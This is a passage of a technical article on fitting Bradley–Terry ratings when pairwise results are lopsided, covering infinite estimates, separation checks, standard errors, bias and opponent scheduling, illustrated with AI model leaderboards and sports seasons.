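# Bradley–Terry ratings when most pairwise results are one-sided: estimates, uncertainty, and use for sorting AI models into tiers

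## The Bradley–Terry model and where one-sided records come from

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical method that uses the results of one-on-one contests to give each contestant a single number, its strength. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had worked out essentially the same method in 1929 for scoring chess tournaments. Statisticians have since applied it to sports leagues and to taste tests, where a judge tries two samples and names the better one. It is now also a common way to rank AI language models. Two models answer the same question or play the same game, and a judge or the rules decide which did better. A computer then estimates every model's strength from all the results together.

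This works well as long as the contestants sometimes beat each other. If one wins nearly every time, it is clearly stronger, but how much stronger is hard to estimate. The size of that gap matters to anyone using a leaderboard to sort AI models into classes of capability or risk.

### The formula

Give each competitor $i$ a strength $\theta_i$, which can be any number, positive or negative. The probability that $i$ beats $j$ is then

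$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta_i - \theta_j))}.$$

When the gap $\theta_i - \theta_j$ is zero, $i$ and $j$ are equally likely to win. As the gap grows, the probability that $i$ wins approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Many papers write the same formula as a ratio. Put $\pi_i = \exp(\theta_i)$ and it becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j},$$

so that, as Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, $\pi_i/\pi_j$ is simply the odds in favour of $i$. The gap is the logarithm of those odds, which means that gaps add where odds multiply. Say one model beats a second in 75% of their games, odds of 3 to 1, and the second beats a third just as often. The formula then implies odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for the first against the third, even if those two have never met. That is a strong assumption,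 and real results sometimes violate it. It is also what allows a leaderboard to rank dozens of models without playing every pair to exhaustion.

Most leaderboards report strengths in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. The conversion multiplies $\theta$ by $400/\ln 10$, about 173.7, so that a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where people vote on chatbot answers, stresses that the factor of 400 only sets the reporting scale and changes neither the fitted probabilities nor the order of the models.

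Only the scale comes from Elo. His original procedure adjusts two players' ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform that ranks models by votes on their answers about scientific literature, preferred the Bradley–Terry fit for that reason.

| Win probability | Odds | Gap (log-odds) | Gap (Elo points) |
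|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 190.8 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 381.7 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 511.5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798.3 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 1,199.8 |

*The Token Games* (2026), a benchmark in which models duel over puzzles, equates a 100-point gap with a win rate of about 64%. Raising the win rate from 50% to 90% takes 382 points. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% takes slightly more, although this changes the result of fewer than one game in a hundred.

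### Why every leaderboard needs an anchor

The formula uses only the differences between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the strengths themselves.

The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression, the standard technique for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each comparison is one row of data, with a column for every competitor. The *SciArena* team enters +1 in the column of the model that appears first, −1 in the column of the model that appears second, and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is whether the first model won, and the fitted weights are the models' strengths. Every row sums to zero, so adding the same constant to every weight does not change the predictions. What statisticians know about logistic regression, including how it fails, also applies to these rankings.

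To give the strengths numerical values, researchers have to fix either one strength or an average. This fixed value is called the anchor, and they can choose it freely. *The Token Games* sets the alphabetically first model to 1000. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts that AI models built, sets the average to 1000. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which pits models against each other at European-style board games, sets the average to 1500 and recentres the ratings for each population it compares. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform where language models play chess, poker and the social-deduction game Werewolf, sets the lowest-rated model to 0.

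A rating on its own therefore does not show how strong a model is. In that report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a chess rating of 189 because a weaker model, DeepSeek V3.2, is set to 0. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same platform, gives the same model a chess rating of 0 because it came last in the new pool. Anchoring on the weakest model also means that adding a still weaker one raises every other model's rating. For their combined leaderboard across games, Plomecka and colleagues avoid this by keeping the average rating of 15 unchanged models at its earlier value.

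The anchor also affects the error bars. DeepSeek V3.2's interval in the earlier table runs from 0 to 0 because its rating is fixed at 0, not because its strength is known more precisely than the other models'. The other ratings are measured relative to it, so their intervals include the uncertainty about its strength.

### Fitting strengths to results

In practice the results are known and the strengths are not. The usual way back is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths under which the observed results are most probable. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that $i$ beats $j$. If the two meet $n_{ij}$ times, $i$ wins $y_{ij}$ of those games, and all games are independent of one another, the likelihood of the whole set of results is

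$$L = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}} (1 - p_{ij})^{\,n_{ij} - y_{ij}}.$$

Take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to $\theta_i$ and set the result to zero. What remains is

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\, p_{ij} = \sum_j y_{ij}.$$

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted strengths predict for competitor $i$, and the right side is the number it actually had. The maximum-likelihood fit makes the two equal for every competitor, a result that Butler and Whelan credit to Fienberg (1979). Only the totals have to match, so a model can do better than predicted against one opponent and worse against another. With more than a few competitors, no simple formula gives the solution, and a computer finds it by repeated approximation.

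The equations for the estimates are easy to solve with two competitors. Suppose models A and B meet 20 times and A wins 17 to 3. Then $20p = 17$, so A's estimated win probability is $p = 0.85$, and the rating gap is $\ln(17/3) = 1.73$, or about 301 Elo points. Two equally strong models would be more than 220 times less likely to produce that exact sequence of results than two models with this gap. A record of 18–2 gives a gap of about 382 points, and 19–1 gives about 511.

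Each time one of B's few upset wins becomes a loss, the rating gap grows by more than it did the time before. Going from three upsets to two adds 80 points, and going from two to one adds 130. At 20–0 the equation becomes $20p = 20$, so $p = 1$, which no finite gap can produce.

Luck can strongly affect the results of twenty games, so analysts usually report a rating gap with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method meant to capture the true gap in 95% of repeated experiments. The interval's coverage is the share of experiments in which the method actually captures the true gap, and it can differ a good deal from 95%.

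### Where the lopsided results come from

Records like A's are common in AI evaluation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave every pair of models the same number of games, and they list some "highly lopsided" matches as a limitation of their design.

One-sided records come partly from the pool, the set of models that a leaderboard compares in one fit. Old models stay in the pool as new ones arrive, and the differences between versions can be large. In the chess ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, five successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5) are rated 50, 284, 622, 693 and 976. The formula gives the newest a 99.5% chance of beating the oldest. The chess ratings of all 39 models in the pool span 1,648 points, which implies odds of about 13,000 to 1 that the top model beats the bottom one. The organisers capped each pair at 40 games, too few to measure such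 odds directly, so the figure comes from multiplying the odds across many smaller gaps.

How one-sided the records are also depends on the task. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so a stronger player seldom loses through bad luck, whereas in poker a weaker player can win by being dealt better cards. The poker ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, which cover 28 of the 39 models, span only 439 points. The chess ratings of the same 28 models span 1,459, so the smaller pool doesn't explain the narrow poker range. The range is narrow even though the organisers remove much of the luck by counting 100 hands as one result and having models replay the same deals with the seats swapped. In the earlier tournament, GPT-5.2 was the only one of ten models to come out ahead of every opponent at poker, and its match win rates ranged from only 57% to 76%.

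The contrast appears even within a single pair of models. Claude Opus 5 lost all 8 of its chess games against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and won all 4 of their checkers games. At poker, GPT-5.6 Sol won 118 to 82 over 200 episodes. The chess and checkers records are short because the organisers' scheduling program reduces the number of games between two models once their order looks settled. The close poker result may partly reflect similar skill, but luck also affects win rates, and therefore the Elo gaps calculated from them.

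One-sided records may also come from repeated games. A language model that meets the same opponent from the same starting position may play nearly the same game each time, so twenty games can amount to only a few distinct ones. The likelihood above assumes that games are independent, so it greatly overstates the evidence in a 20–0 record of near-identical games.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had some reason to worry about this, since their models unanimously favoured one chess opening, the Sicilian Defence. They ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed, and the spread between the top and bottom models was 1,263 points, compared with 1,325 in the first tournament. So the shared opening preference explains little of the lopsidedness in chess. But chess games can still diverge at many points after the opening, so I would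 not extend the result to tasks with a fixed prompt and only a few sensible answers.

How one-sided the results are also depends on the judge. The rules of chess determine whether a game ended in checkmate, and a program can check the answers to some other tasks. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give this as the main argument for using games, because they consider the judgements of people and AI judges "highly noisy". Such noise pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose one model gives the better answer 95% of the time, and a judge picks the wrong winner 20% of the time. The recorded win rate is then $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 77\%$, and the fitted gap drops from 511 points to 210. With that judge, even a model that always gave the better answer would win only 80% of the time.

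Records from human preference votes tend to be moderate. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 244,978 match-ups among 57 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. They singled out gpt-4-turbo, then among the strongest models, for its strong imbalance of 12,288 wins to 3,979 losses, a win rate of about 76%. Against a single opponent, that record would imply a rating gap of 196 points, well below the gap for the mildest record in the running example.

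Two people can reasonably prefer different answers, so "noise" is not quite the right word for disagreement among voters. The figure dates from 2024 and is an average over many opponents, some of which gpt-4-turbo surely beat more often.

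## When no finite estimate exists

When A beats B in all 20 of their games, the likelihood of the record is $p^{20}$, where $p$ is A's win probability. In terms of the gap $\theta$ this is

$$L(\theta) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}\right)^{20}.$$

If model A wins all 20 of its games against model B, the likelihood is $p^{20}$, where $p$ is the probability that A wins a game. A wider rating gap always raises $p$ and therefore the likelihood, so no finite gap maximizes it. If B wins just one of the 20 games, the likelihood becomes $p^{19}(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.95$ and gives a finite estimate of the gap.

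| Gap (Elo points) | Likelihood of 20–0 | Likelihood of 19–1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 |
| 400 | 0.149 | 0.0149 |
| 511 | 0.358 | 0.0189 |
| 800 | 0.820 | 0.0082 |
| 1,200 | 0.980 | 0.00098 |
| 1,600 | 0.998 | 0.00010 |

The 19–1 column peaks at a gap of 511 points and then falls, because a very wide gap makes B's one win very improbable. The 20–0 column keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so no finite gap is best. In this case, statisticians say that the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite or does not exist.

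### Ford's condition

The same failure can be harder to spot in a larger pool. Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) proved that finite estimates exist if and only if, for every way of splitting the pool into two groups, at least one model in each group has beaten a model in the other.

To see why, suppose some group of models has never lost to the rest of the pool, and add the same amount to the strength of each model in the group. Only the gaps between the group and the other models grow, and the group won every game between them, so the likelihood rises no matter how much has already been added. If instead, for every way of splitting the pool into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other, then raising one group infinitely far above the other drives the probability of some observed upset to zero, and the likelihood with it. The maximum must then lie at finite strengths.

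An equivalent condition uses arrows drawn from each winner to each model it has beaten. Finite estimates exist when the arrows lead, directly or through other models, from any model to any other. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) call this property strong connection in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. A 20–0 record for model A over model B therefore doesn't prevent finite estimates if a third model has lost to B and beaten A, since the arrows then lead from B back to A.

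Any competitor that has won or lost every game breaks the condition. This is not rare, even in professional sport. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, notes that the National Football League's 2007 and 2008 regular seasons both failed it. In 2008, the Detroit Lions lost every regular-season game.

The condition can also fail when every competitor has both won and lost. In an example from Butler and Whelan, teams a and b beat each other once, teams c and d beat each other once, and a beats c in the only other game. The pair {a, b} has never lost to {c, d}, so the estimated gap between the two pairs is infinite, even though they have played each other only once.

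Choosing a different anchor does not produce a finite estimate. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that the same condition applies whichever anchor the analyst picks. The anchor does affect which ratings are infinite. If a strong team is fixed at zero, a winless team's rating is minus infinity and the other ratings can stay finite. If the winless team is fixed at zero, as on a leaderboard that anchors on its weakest model, every other rating is infinite.

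In logistic regression, this failure is usually called separation, and Albert and Anderson (1984) distinguished two forms of it. Under complete separation, the competitors can be ranked so that the winner of every game is above the loser. The 20–0 record is the simplest case, and its likelihood approaches 1 as the estimated gap grows. Under quasi-complete separation, some competitors have traded wins and must share a rank, but at least one game has its winner ranked above its loser and no game has its winner ranked below. Some gaps are then infinite and others finite, and the likelihood approaches a value below 1. The quasi-complete form is more likely on an AI leaderboard, because models of similar strength usually win some games against each other.

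### Sorting the pairs

Butler and Whelan turned the arrows into a procedure that finds every infinite gap before anyone fits a model.

1. Draw an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if $i$ has beaten $j$ at least once. One win and 200 wins give the same arrow.
2. Work out which competitors each one can reach by following arrows. A standard algorithm does this in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the pool's size, which is about 59,000 for 39 models and takes a computer no noticeable time.
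3. Sort the pairs. If each can reach the other, their gap is finite. If only one can reach the other, it is infinitely far ahead. If neither can, the results do not determine the gap at all.
4. Discard the games played across infinite gaps and fit the rest by maximum likelihood in the ordinary way.

In a round robin of four models, A beat B, B beat C, C beat A, and D lost to all three. With arrows drawn from winner to loser, each model in the cycle can reach the other two (A reaches C through B, for example). All three can reach D, but no arrow leaves D. The rating gaps within the cycle are therefore finite and the gaps to D are infinite, which is quasi-complete separation. The final step uses only the three games of the cycle. Each model in it won one and lost one, so the fit makes them equally strong, and the likelihood approaches $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$.

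If we add a fifth model, E, whose only game was a loss to A, no path of arrows connects D and E in either direction, because neither has beaten any model.

| Pair | Who can reach whom | Gap | Fitted win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of A, B, C | Each reaches the other | 0 | 50% |
| A, B or C against D or E | Only the first reaches the second | Infinite | 100% |
| D against E | Neither | Undetermined | Anything from 0% to 100% |

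A single upset can rearrange this table. If D beats C in a rematch, D can reach C, then A, then B, and all the gaps among those four become finite. D can also reach E through A, so the fit places D infinitely far above E, even though the two have never played.

Butler and Whelan applied the procedure to the 1998 football season of the Western Athletic Conference, a group of 16 American college teams. By 18 October most teams had played only three conference games, and many gaps were infinite or undetermined. San Jose State, for example, stood infinitely far above Brigham Young, so Brigham Young's probability of beating them was zero under the maximum-likelihood fit. Within the week Brigham Young beat San Jose State and Fresno State beat Texas-El Paso, so two of the week's eight results had a fitted probability of zero. By the end of the season 13 of the 16 teams had finite gaps among themselves,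 and three weak teams remained infinitely far below them.

### What the software prints instead

When an estimate is infinite, a computer program still prints a finite number, which can look like an ordinary estimate. Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, demonstrated this with the first 262 games of the 2014–15 National Basketball Association (NBA) season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games. Kosmidis and Firth fixed the strength of the San Antonio Spurs, the previous season's champions, at zero and fitted the Bradley–Terry model with the standard logistic-regression routine in the statistical language R.

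For the 76ers, the routine returned a strength of −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and gave no warning. Taken literally, this estimate makes the Spurs favourites over the 76ers at about 227 million to 1. The true maximum-likelihood estimate is minus infinity, as Kosmidis and Firth confirmed with a separate program that checks for separation.

The standard error is more misleading than the estimate. A Wald test divides the estimate by its standard error and treats a result above about 2 or below about −2 as evidence of a difference. Here the result is −0.02, so the test gives no evidence of any difference between a team with no wins in 17 games and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17. The 95% interval runs from about −1,675 to +1,637 on the log-odds scale, which is wide enough to include any plausible gap in either direction.

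R's routine improves the estimate in steps and stops when another step hardly changes the fit. For the 20–0 record, each step adds $1/p$ to the gap, where $p$ is the current estimate of A's win probability. This increase is soon almost exactly 1 log-odds unit, or 174 Elo points. Starting from zero, ten steps give a gap of 11.2 with a standard error of about 61, and twenty steps give a gap of 21.2 with a standard error of about 9,000. The standard error increases much faster than the estimate because the likelihood gets flatter as the gap grows. Running the program longer therefore increases A's estimated lead while making the evidence for that lead look weaker. Yet if the two models were equally good, A would win all 20 games only about once in a million attempts.

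Some programs report when they reach their limit on the number of steps, and Butler and Whelan observe that the usual reason is an infinite estimate. But the NBA fit stopped normally, so the absence of a message doesn't show that the estimates are finite. Checking the arrows directly is safer, and it is easy for pairwise results.

### How likely separation is

An organiser comparing two models can calculate in advance the chance that one will win every game, which would leave no finite estimate. If A's true win probability is 95%, A sweeps 20 games with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If it is 99%, the chance of a sweep is 82%. To bring that chance below 5%, the organiser would need 59 games in the first case and 299 in the second.

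For larger pools, *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) contains a simple bound. Suppose $d$ models form a connected pool, every pair that meets plays at least $m$ games, and the widest gap in the pool corresponds to odds of $\kappa$ to 1. Then

$$P(\text{no finite estimate}) \le d(d-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^{m}.$$

For ten models with a widest gap of 400 Elo points and 100 games per pair, the bound is 0.7%. With 40 games per pair, it exceeds 1, so it is useless. The bound is pessimistic because it is based on the chance that, in every pair that played, each model beat the other at least once, and Ford's condition requires much less.

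Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, found a condition that looks at the pool as a whole. Let $n$ be the total number of comparisons and $n_{ij}$ the number between $i$ and $j$. Build a matrix whose entry for two different models is

$$-\frac{n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{n},$$

and choose the diagonal entries so that every row sums to zero. This is the normalised information matrix, in which $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ is the information from one game. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, for the same reason that the ratings need an anchor. The second-smallest, $\lambda_2$, measures how firmly the pool holds together. It is small when some group of models has played few games against the rest, or has played many but with such wide gaps that upsets hardly ever occur. The theorem states that

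$$\text{if } \lambda_2 \ge \frac{2\ln d}{n}, \quad \text{then} \quad P(\text{no finite estimate}) \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For each possible group of models, the proof bounds the chance that the group never loses to a model outside it. That chance is the product of the relevant win probabilities, and it is at most $\exp\left(-\sum n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\right)$, where the sum covers all pairs with one model inside the group and one outside. A large $\lambda_2$ makes this sum large for every group, and adding these bounds over all groups gives the result.

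Bong and Rinaldo's version of this step multiplies the sum by 3/2, which makes the limit too low for one-sided records. For 20 games with a 95% win probability in each, it gives an upper limit of 24% when the actual chance is 36%. Adding over the groups more carefully gives the theorem's stated limit without this factor for pools of seven or more models, so the error does not affect the theorem for a typical leaderboard.

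The widest gap matters through $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for equal opponents and 0.0099 when one side wins 99% of the time. In a round-robin where each pair plays $m$ games and no gap exceeds odds of $M$ to 1, the condition certainly holds if

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln d}{d}\cdot\frac{(1+M)^2}{M}.$$

Under the formula, ten models whose ratings span 400 points need 6 games per pair. They need 47 if the ratings span 800 points and 462 if they span 1,200. The 39 chess models of Plomecka and colleagues, whose ratings span 1,648 points, would need about 2,480 games per pair, but the organisers allowed at most 40. Far fewer games can be enough in practice, because the formula treats every pair as if it were the most lopsided one, while most of the upsets that connect the pool come from games between models of similar strength.

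The guarantee is weak at this scale. The limit $2/\sqrt{d}$ is 63% for ten models and 32% for 39, and it reaches 5% only at 1,600. For four or fewer models it is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out. The condition also depends on the true win probabilities, which the organiser does not know before the games. For a leaderboard, the condition is mainly useful for identifying the problem to fix, which is the group with the fewest expected upsets against the rest.

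Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, give a much stronger guarantee for very large pools. The chance of failure is at most $1/d^2$ for large enough $d$, provided that $n\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\ln d)^2$. But they assume that the widest gap stays below a fixed limit as the pool grows, which is doubtful for a leaderboard that keeps its old models while stronger ones keep arriving.

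### What to report

If the check finds separation, a report should list the affected gaps as "infinite" or "undetermined" and omit the program's number and standard error. Butler and Whelan show that a complete maximum-likelihood summary has three parts: the groups within which all gaps are finite, the strengths inside each group, and the relation between each pair of groups. A reader also needs the number of games played between the groups, because the estimated gap is infinite whether it rests on 200 straight wins or on one.

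For a single ranking of the whole pool, Butler and Whelan propose the round-robin winning percentage, the share of games a competitor would be expected to win if it played every other competitor equally often:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j\ne i} p_{ij}.$$

An infinite rating gap counts as a win probability of 1 or 0, and an undetermined gap as 1/2. In the five-model example, A, B and C each score 75%, and D and E each score 12.5%.

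This number is always finite, but it doesn't show how much of the ranking depends on the convention of counting an undetermined pair as 1/2. At the end of the 1998 season, Nevada-Las Vegas and Hawaii had each lost all eight of their conference games and had not played each other. Nevada-Las Vegas still ranked higher, with 6.7% against 3.3%, because it had not played New Mexico either and so received 1/2 for each of two undetermined pairs. Hawaii had lost to New Mexico and received 1/2 for only one. A table of these percentages should therefore mark the undetermined pairs.

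## How much a one-sided record says about the size of a gap

One upset is enough to make the estimated gap between two models finite, but the estimate can still be very imprecise. Suppose A beats B 19–1. If the two were equally strong, A would win at least 19 of 20 games only about once in 50,000 attempts, so there is little doubt that A is stronger. The size of the gap is far less certain. The fitted gap is 511 Elo points, but a 19–1 record is almost as likely if the true gap is 301 points and A wins 85% of games (a 14% chance) as if the true gap is 798 points and A wins 99% (a 17% chance).

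### Information and standard error

A gap can be estimated more precisely when the log-likelihood curves more sharply at its peak. If the log-likelihood is nearly flat there, a wide range of gaps fits the results about equally well.

For $y$ wins in $n$ games, the log-likelihood of a gap $\theta$ is

$$\ell(\theta) = y \ln p + (n-y)\ln(1-p).$$

A small increase in the gap raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The first derivative of the log-likelihood is therefore $y - np$, and the second is $-np(1-p)$. The information is the second derivative with its sign reversed, and the standard error is one over its square root:

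$$I = n\,p(1-p), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

This large-sample formula gives the approximate standard error in log-odds, and multiplying by 173.7 converts it to Elo points. The table applies the formula to 100 games.

| True win rate | Gap (Elo points) | Information in 100 games | Standard error (Elo points) | Games needed to match 100 even games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
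| 50% | 0 | 25.00 | 34.7 | 100 |
| 75% | 190.8 | 18.75 | 40.1 | 133 |
| 90% | 381.7 | 9.00 | 57.9 | 278 |
| 95% | 511.5 | 4.75 | 79.7 | 526 |
| 99% | 798.3 | 0.99 | 174.6 | 2,525 |

One-sided games give less information about the size of a rating gap, even though they give a more precise estimate of the win rate. After 100 games, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points for equal opponents and only 1 point when one side wins 99% of the time. But each percentage point corresponds to about 175 Elo points near 99%, compared with about 7 near 50%.

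When A almost always wins, $p$ is close to 1 and the information is close to $n(1-p)$, the expected number of upsets. So even a long record gives an imprecise estimate of the gap if it contains few upsets. For example, a hundred games at a 99% win rate contain one upset on average.

The true win rate is unknown in practice, so analysts use the estimated rate in the formula. For two models, the squared standard error is then exactly one over A's wins plus one over A's losses. A 17–3 record gives a standard error of 109 Elo points, 18–2 gives 129, and 19–1 gives 178. Halving the standard error for the 19–1 record would require about 80 games at the same win rate, including four losses.

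The formula also assumes that the $n$ games are independent. Plomecka and colleagues report that their own scheduling software violated this assumption. In two of their team games, two copies of one model play two copies of another, and the software counted each result four times, once for every pair of opposing players. This halves the standard error without adding any evidence. They simulated the scheduling of one of these games, Word Association, with each result counted four times and then once. Among the pairs of models whose order the software treated as at least 95% certain, 1.68% were in the wrong order with the fourfold count, compared with 0.26% with the single count, which led the software to schedule more games.

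### Why large gaps tend to come out too large

With only 20 games, every possible record can be listed, so no approximation is needed. Suppose A's true win rate is 95%, so the true gap is 511 points.

| Record | Share of experiments | Estimated gap (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | 35.8% | Infinite |
| 19–1 | 37.7% | 511 |
| 18–2 | 18.9% | 382 |
| 17–3 | 6.0% | 301 |
| 16–4 or closer | 1.6% | 241 or less |

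More than a third of these experiments give an infinite estimate, so the average estimate is infinite too. Leaving out the sweeps gives an average of 447 points, which is too low because the sweeps are the records in which A did best.

Longer matches make sweeps rare, but maximum likelihood still tends to overestimate the gap. In 100 games at a 95% win rate, A should lose about five. If it loses only three, the estimated gap is 604 points, which is 92 too high. If it loses seven, the estimate is 449, which is 62 too low. These two records are about equally likely (14% and 11%), but the errors do not cancel, because each loss removed from A's record raises the estimate by more than the last.

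The average error, or bias, is approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{2p-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}.$$

Expanding the log-odds around the true win rate to second order gives this result. The bias is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, so on average the estimate overstates the stronger model's lead. For 100 games at a 95% win rate, the bias is about 16 points, leaving aside the 0.6% chance of a sweep. The standard error is 80 points, so correcting the bias would still leave most of the uncertainty. The bias also shrinks faster than the standard error as games accumulate, in proportion to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

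The 16-point bias is an average, and any single estimate may be too low. But the widest gap on a leaderboard is exaggerated by more than that on average, because the widest estimates are more likely to come from records in which the stronger model was also lucky.

### Measuring a wide gap in steps

An organiser can estimate the gap between two distant models by placing other models between them and adding up the smaller gaps, instead of playing many predictable games between the two. If the total number of games is fixed, the organiser then has to decide how many steps to use.

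Let $D$ be the whole gap in log-odds. Split it into $k$ equal steps and give each step $N/k$ of the $N$ games. If $p$ is the stronger model's win probability within one step, the estimate for that step has variance $k/(N p(1-p))$. The steps use separate games, so their variances add:

$$\text{variance} = k \cdot \frac{k}{N\,p(1-p)} = \frac{k^2}{N\,p(1-p)}.$$

More steps make each game less predictable, which raises $p(1-p)$. They also leave fewer games for each step and add more errors together, which is why $k^2$ appears on top. Writing $\delta = D/k$ for the length of a step turns the formula into

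$$\text{variance} = \frac{D^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}.$$

The best step $\delta$ maximizes $\delta^2 p(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\frac{\delta}{2}\tanh\frac{\delta}{2} = 1$, so $\delta \approx 2.40$, which is about 417 Elo points or a win rate of about 92%. The best opponents for this purpose are therefore clearly weaker or stronger, but close enough that the weaker side still wins about 8% of games.

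Take a gap of 1,145 Elo points, which corresponds to odds of 729 to 1, and a budget of 300 games.

| Steps | Win rate within each step | Games per step | Standard error of the whole gap (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct play) | 99.9% | 300 | 271 |
| 2 | 96.4% | 150 | 108 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 75 | 109 |
| 6 | 75.0% | 50 | 139 |
| 12 | 63.4% | 25 | 250 |

Estimating the gap in three steps gives about one seventh of the variance of direct play. The variance for direct play also understates the uncertainty, because the stronger model would win all 300 games about 66% of the time, leaving no finite estimate. With three steps, the chance of a sweep in any of them is below one in 10,000.

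Playing two models against a single opponent halfway between them, instead of against each other, reduces the variance only if the gap exceeds about 578 points, which is a win rate of 96.5%. At a true win rate of 95%, the formula gives a standard error of about 178 points for 20 direct games between A and B. If A and B each played 10 games against a model halfway between them instead, the standard error would rise to 199 points.

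All of this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds along the chain. If the weakest AI model's way of playing works unusually well against the strongest, games against the models in between will not reveal it. More of those games would narrow the uncertainty around the estimated gap but would not correct this error.

A few direct games can provide a limited check on the chain. If the true odds are 729 to 1, 40 games will include an upset only about 5% of the time, so an upset would be some reason to doubt the chain. A 40–0 record would not prove the chain right, since much smaller gaps often produce the same record.

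### Choosing opponents across a whole pool

A leaderboard has to place every model, including those that are close together. Bong and Rinaldo studied a pool of $d$ competitors with strengths spread evenly from $-B$ to $B$, where each competitor plays only those within $W$ places of it in the ranking. If every such pair plays $T$ games, their upper limit on the total error is proportional to

$$\frac{d^3}{T\,W^3}\,e^{4BW/d}.$$

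An earlier limit by Shah and colleagues (2016) contained $e^{4B}$ instead, so it depended on the gap between the best and worst competitors even if those two never met. The only gaps that affect the new limit are those between competitors that play each other. For a pool with ratings as spread out as the chess ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, and with opponents at most a tenth of the ranking apart, the exponential factor falls from about 170 million to about 7. Bong and Rinaldo simulated 100 competitors with five games per compared pair, and the average error grew much more like the new limit than the old one.

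The $W^3$ in the denominator raises the upper limit on the error when the range of opponents is too narrow. For a fixed total number of games, the limit is lowest when the furthest permitted opponent is 1 log-odds unit (174 Elo points) away. The true error may be lowest at a different distance, since the formula gives only an upper limit.

A different kind of simulation gave a similar answer. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard built into consumer apps, where users occasionally choose among replies from two or three anonymous models. The platform normally compares only models whose current ratings differ by less than a set threshold, a method called proximity sampling. Before using it, the developers ran simulations with 100 models, true ratings from 400 to 1,400, and 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons. The fitted ratings came closest to the true ones at a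 threshold of about 150 points.

The total variance of all the ratings, calculated from the information matrix, was high for very narrow thresholds, because distant models were connected only through long chains of comparisons. It rose again for wide thresholds, because many results were predictable. Proximity sampling reduced the total variance by 37% compared with random pairing at 10,000 comparisons, and by 32% at a million. Random pairing would need about 59% and 46% more comparisons, respectively, to reach the same variance.

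The 150-point threshold is much smaller than the 417-point step derived above because a leaderboard must separate neighbouring models, while the chain is designed to measure one wide gap. A game between equals gives about 3.3 times as much information about the gap between those two models as a game with a 92% favourite. The simulation also included some comparisons from outside the threshold, which helped connect distant parts of the pool.

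The advantage was smaller when Wang and colleagues replayed real votes. They took 1,093,875 Chatbot Arena comparisons among 129 models, fitted ratings to the first 20%, and then added the rest in date order, with or without a limit on the rating difference between opponents. When the limit was below about 250 points, restricting votes this way (proximity sampling) had no consistent advantage, because many models had too few votes against close opponents. With a wider limit, it reached an error of 3.07 points using 66% of the votes, while the unrestricted method needed 75% to reach 3.00. These errors are measured against ratings fitted to the whole dataset, because the models' true strengths are unknown.

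The organiser also does not know which models are closest in rating to a new one. Inclusion Arena finds them by binary search. The new model plays the middle-ranked model, moves to the upper or lower half of the ranking according to the result, and repeats. Each round in the replay had ten comparisons, which leave a standard error of 110 points even against an equal opponent. With a 150-point threshold, the search could therefore easily start the model off against the wrong opponents. Later refits can correct this as more votes arrive.

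### Scheduling games to settle the order

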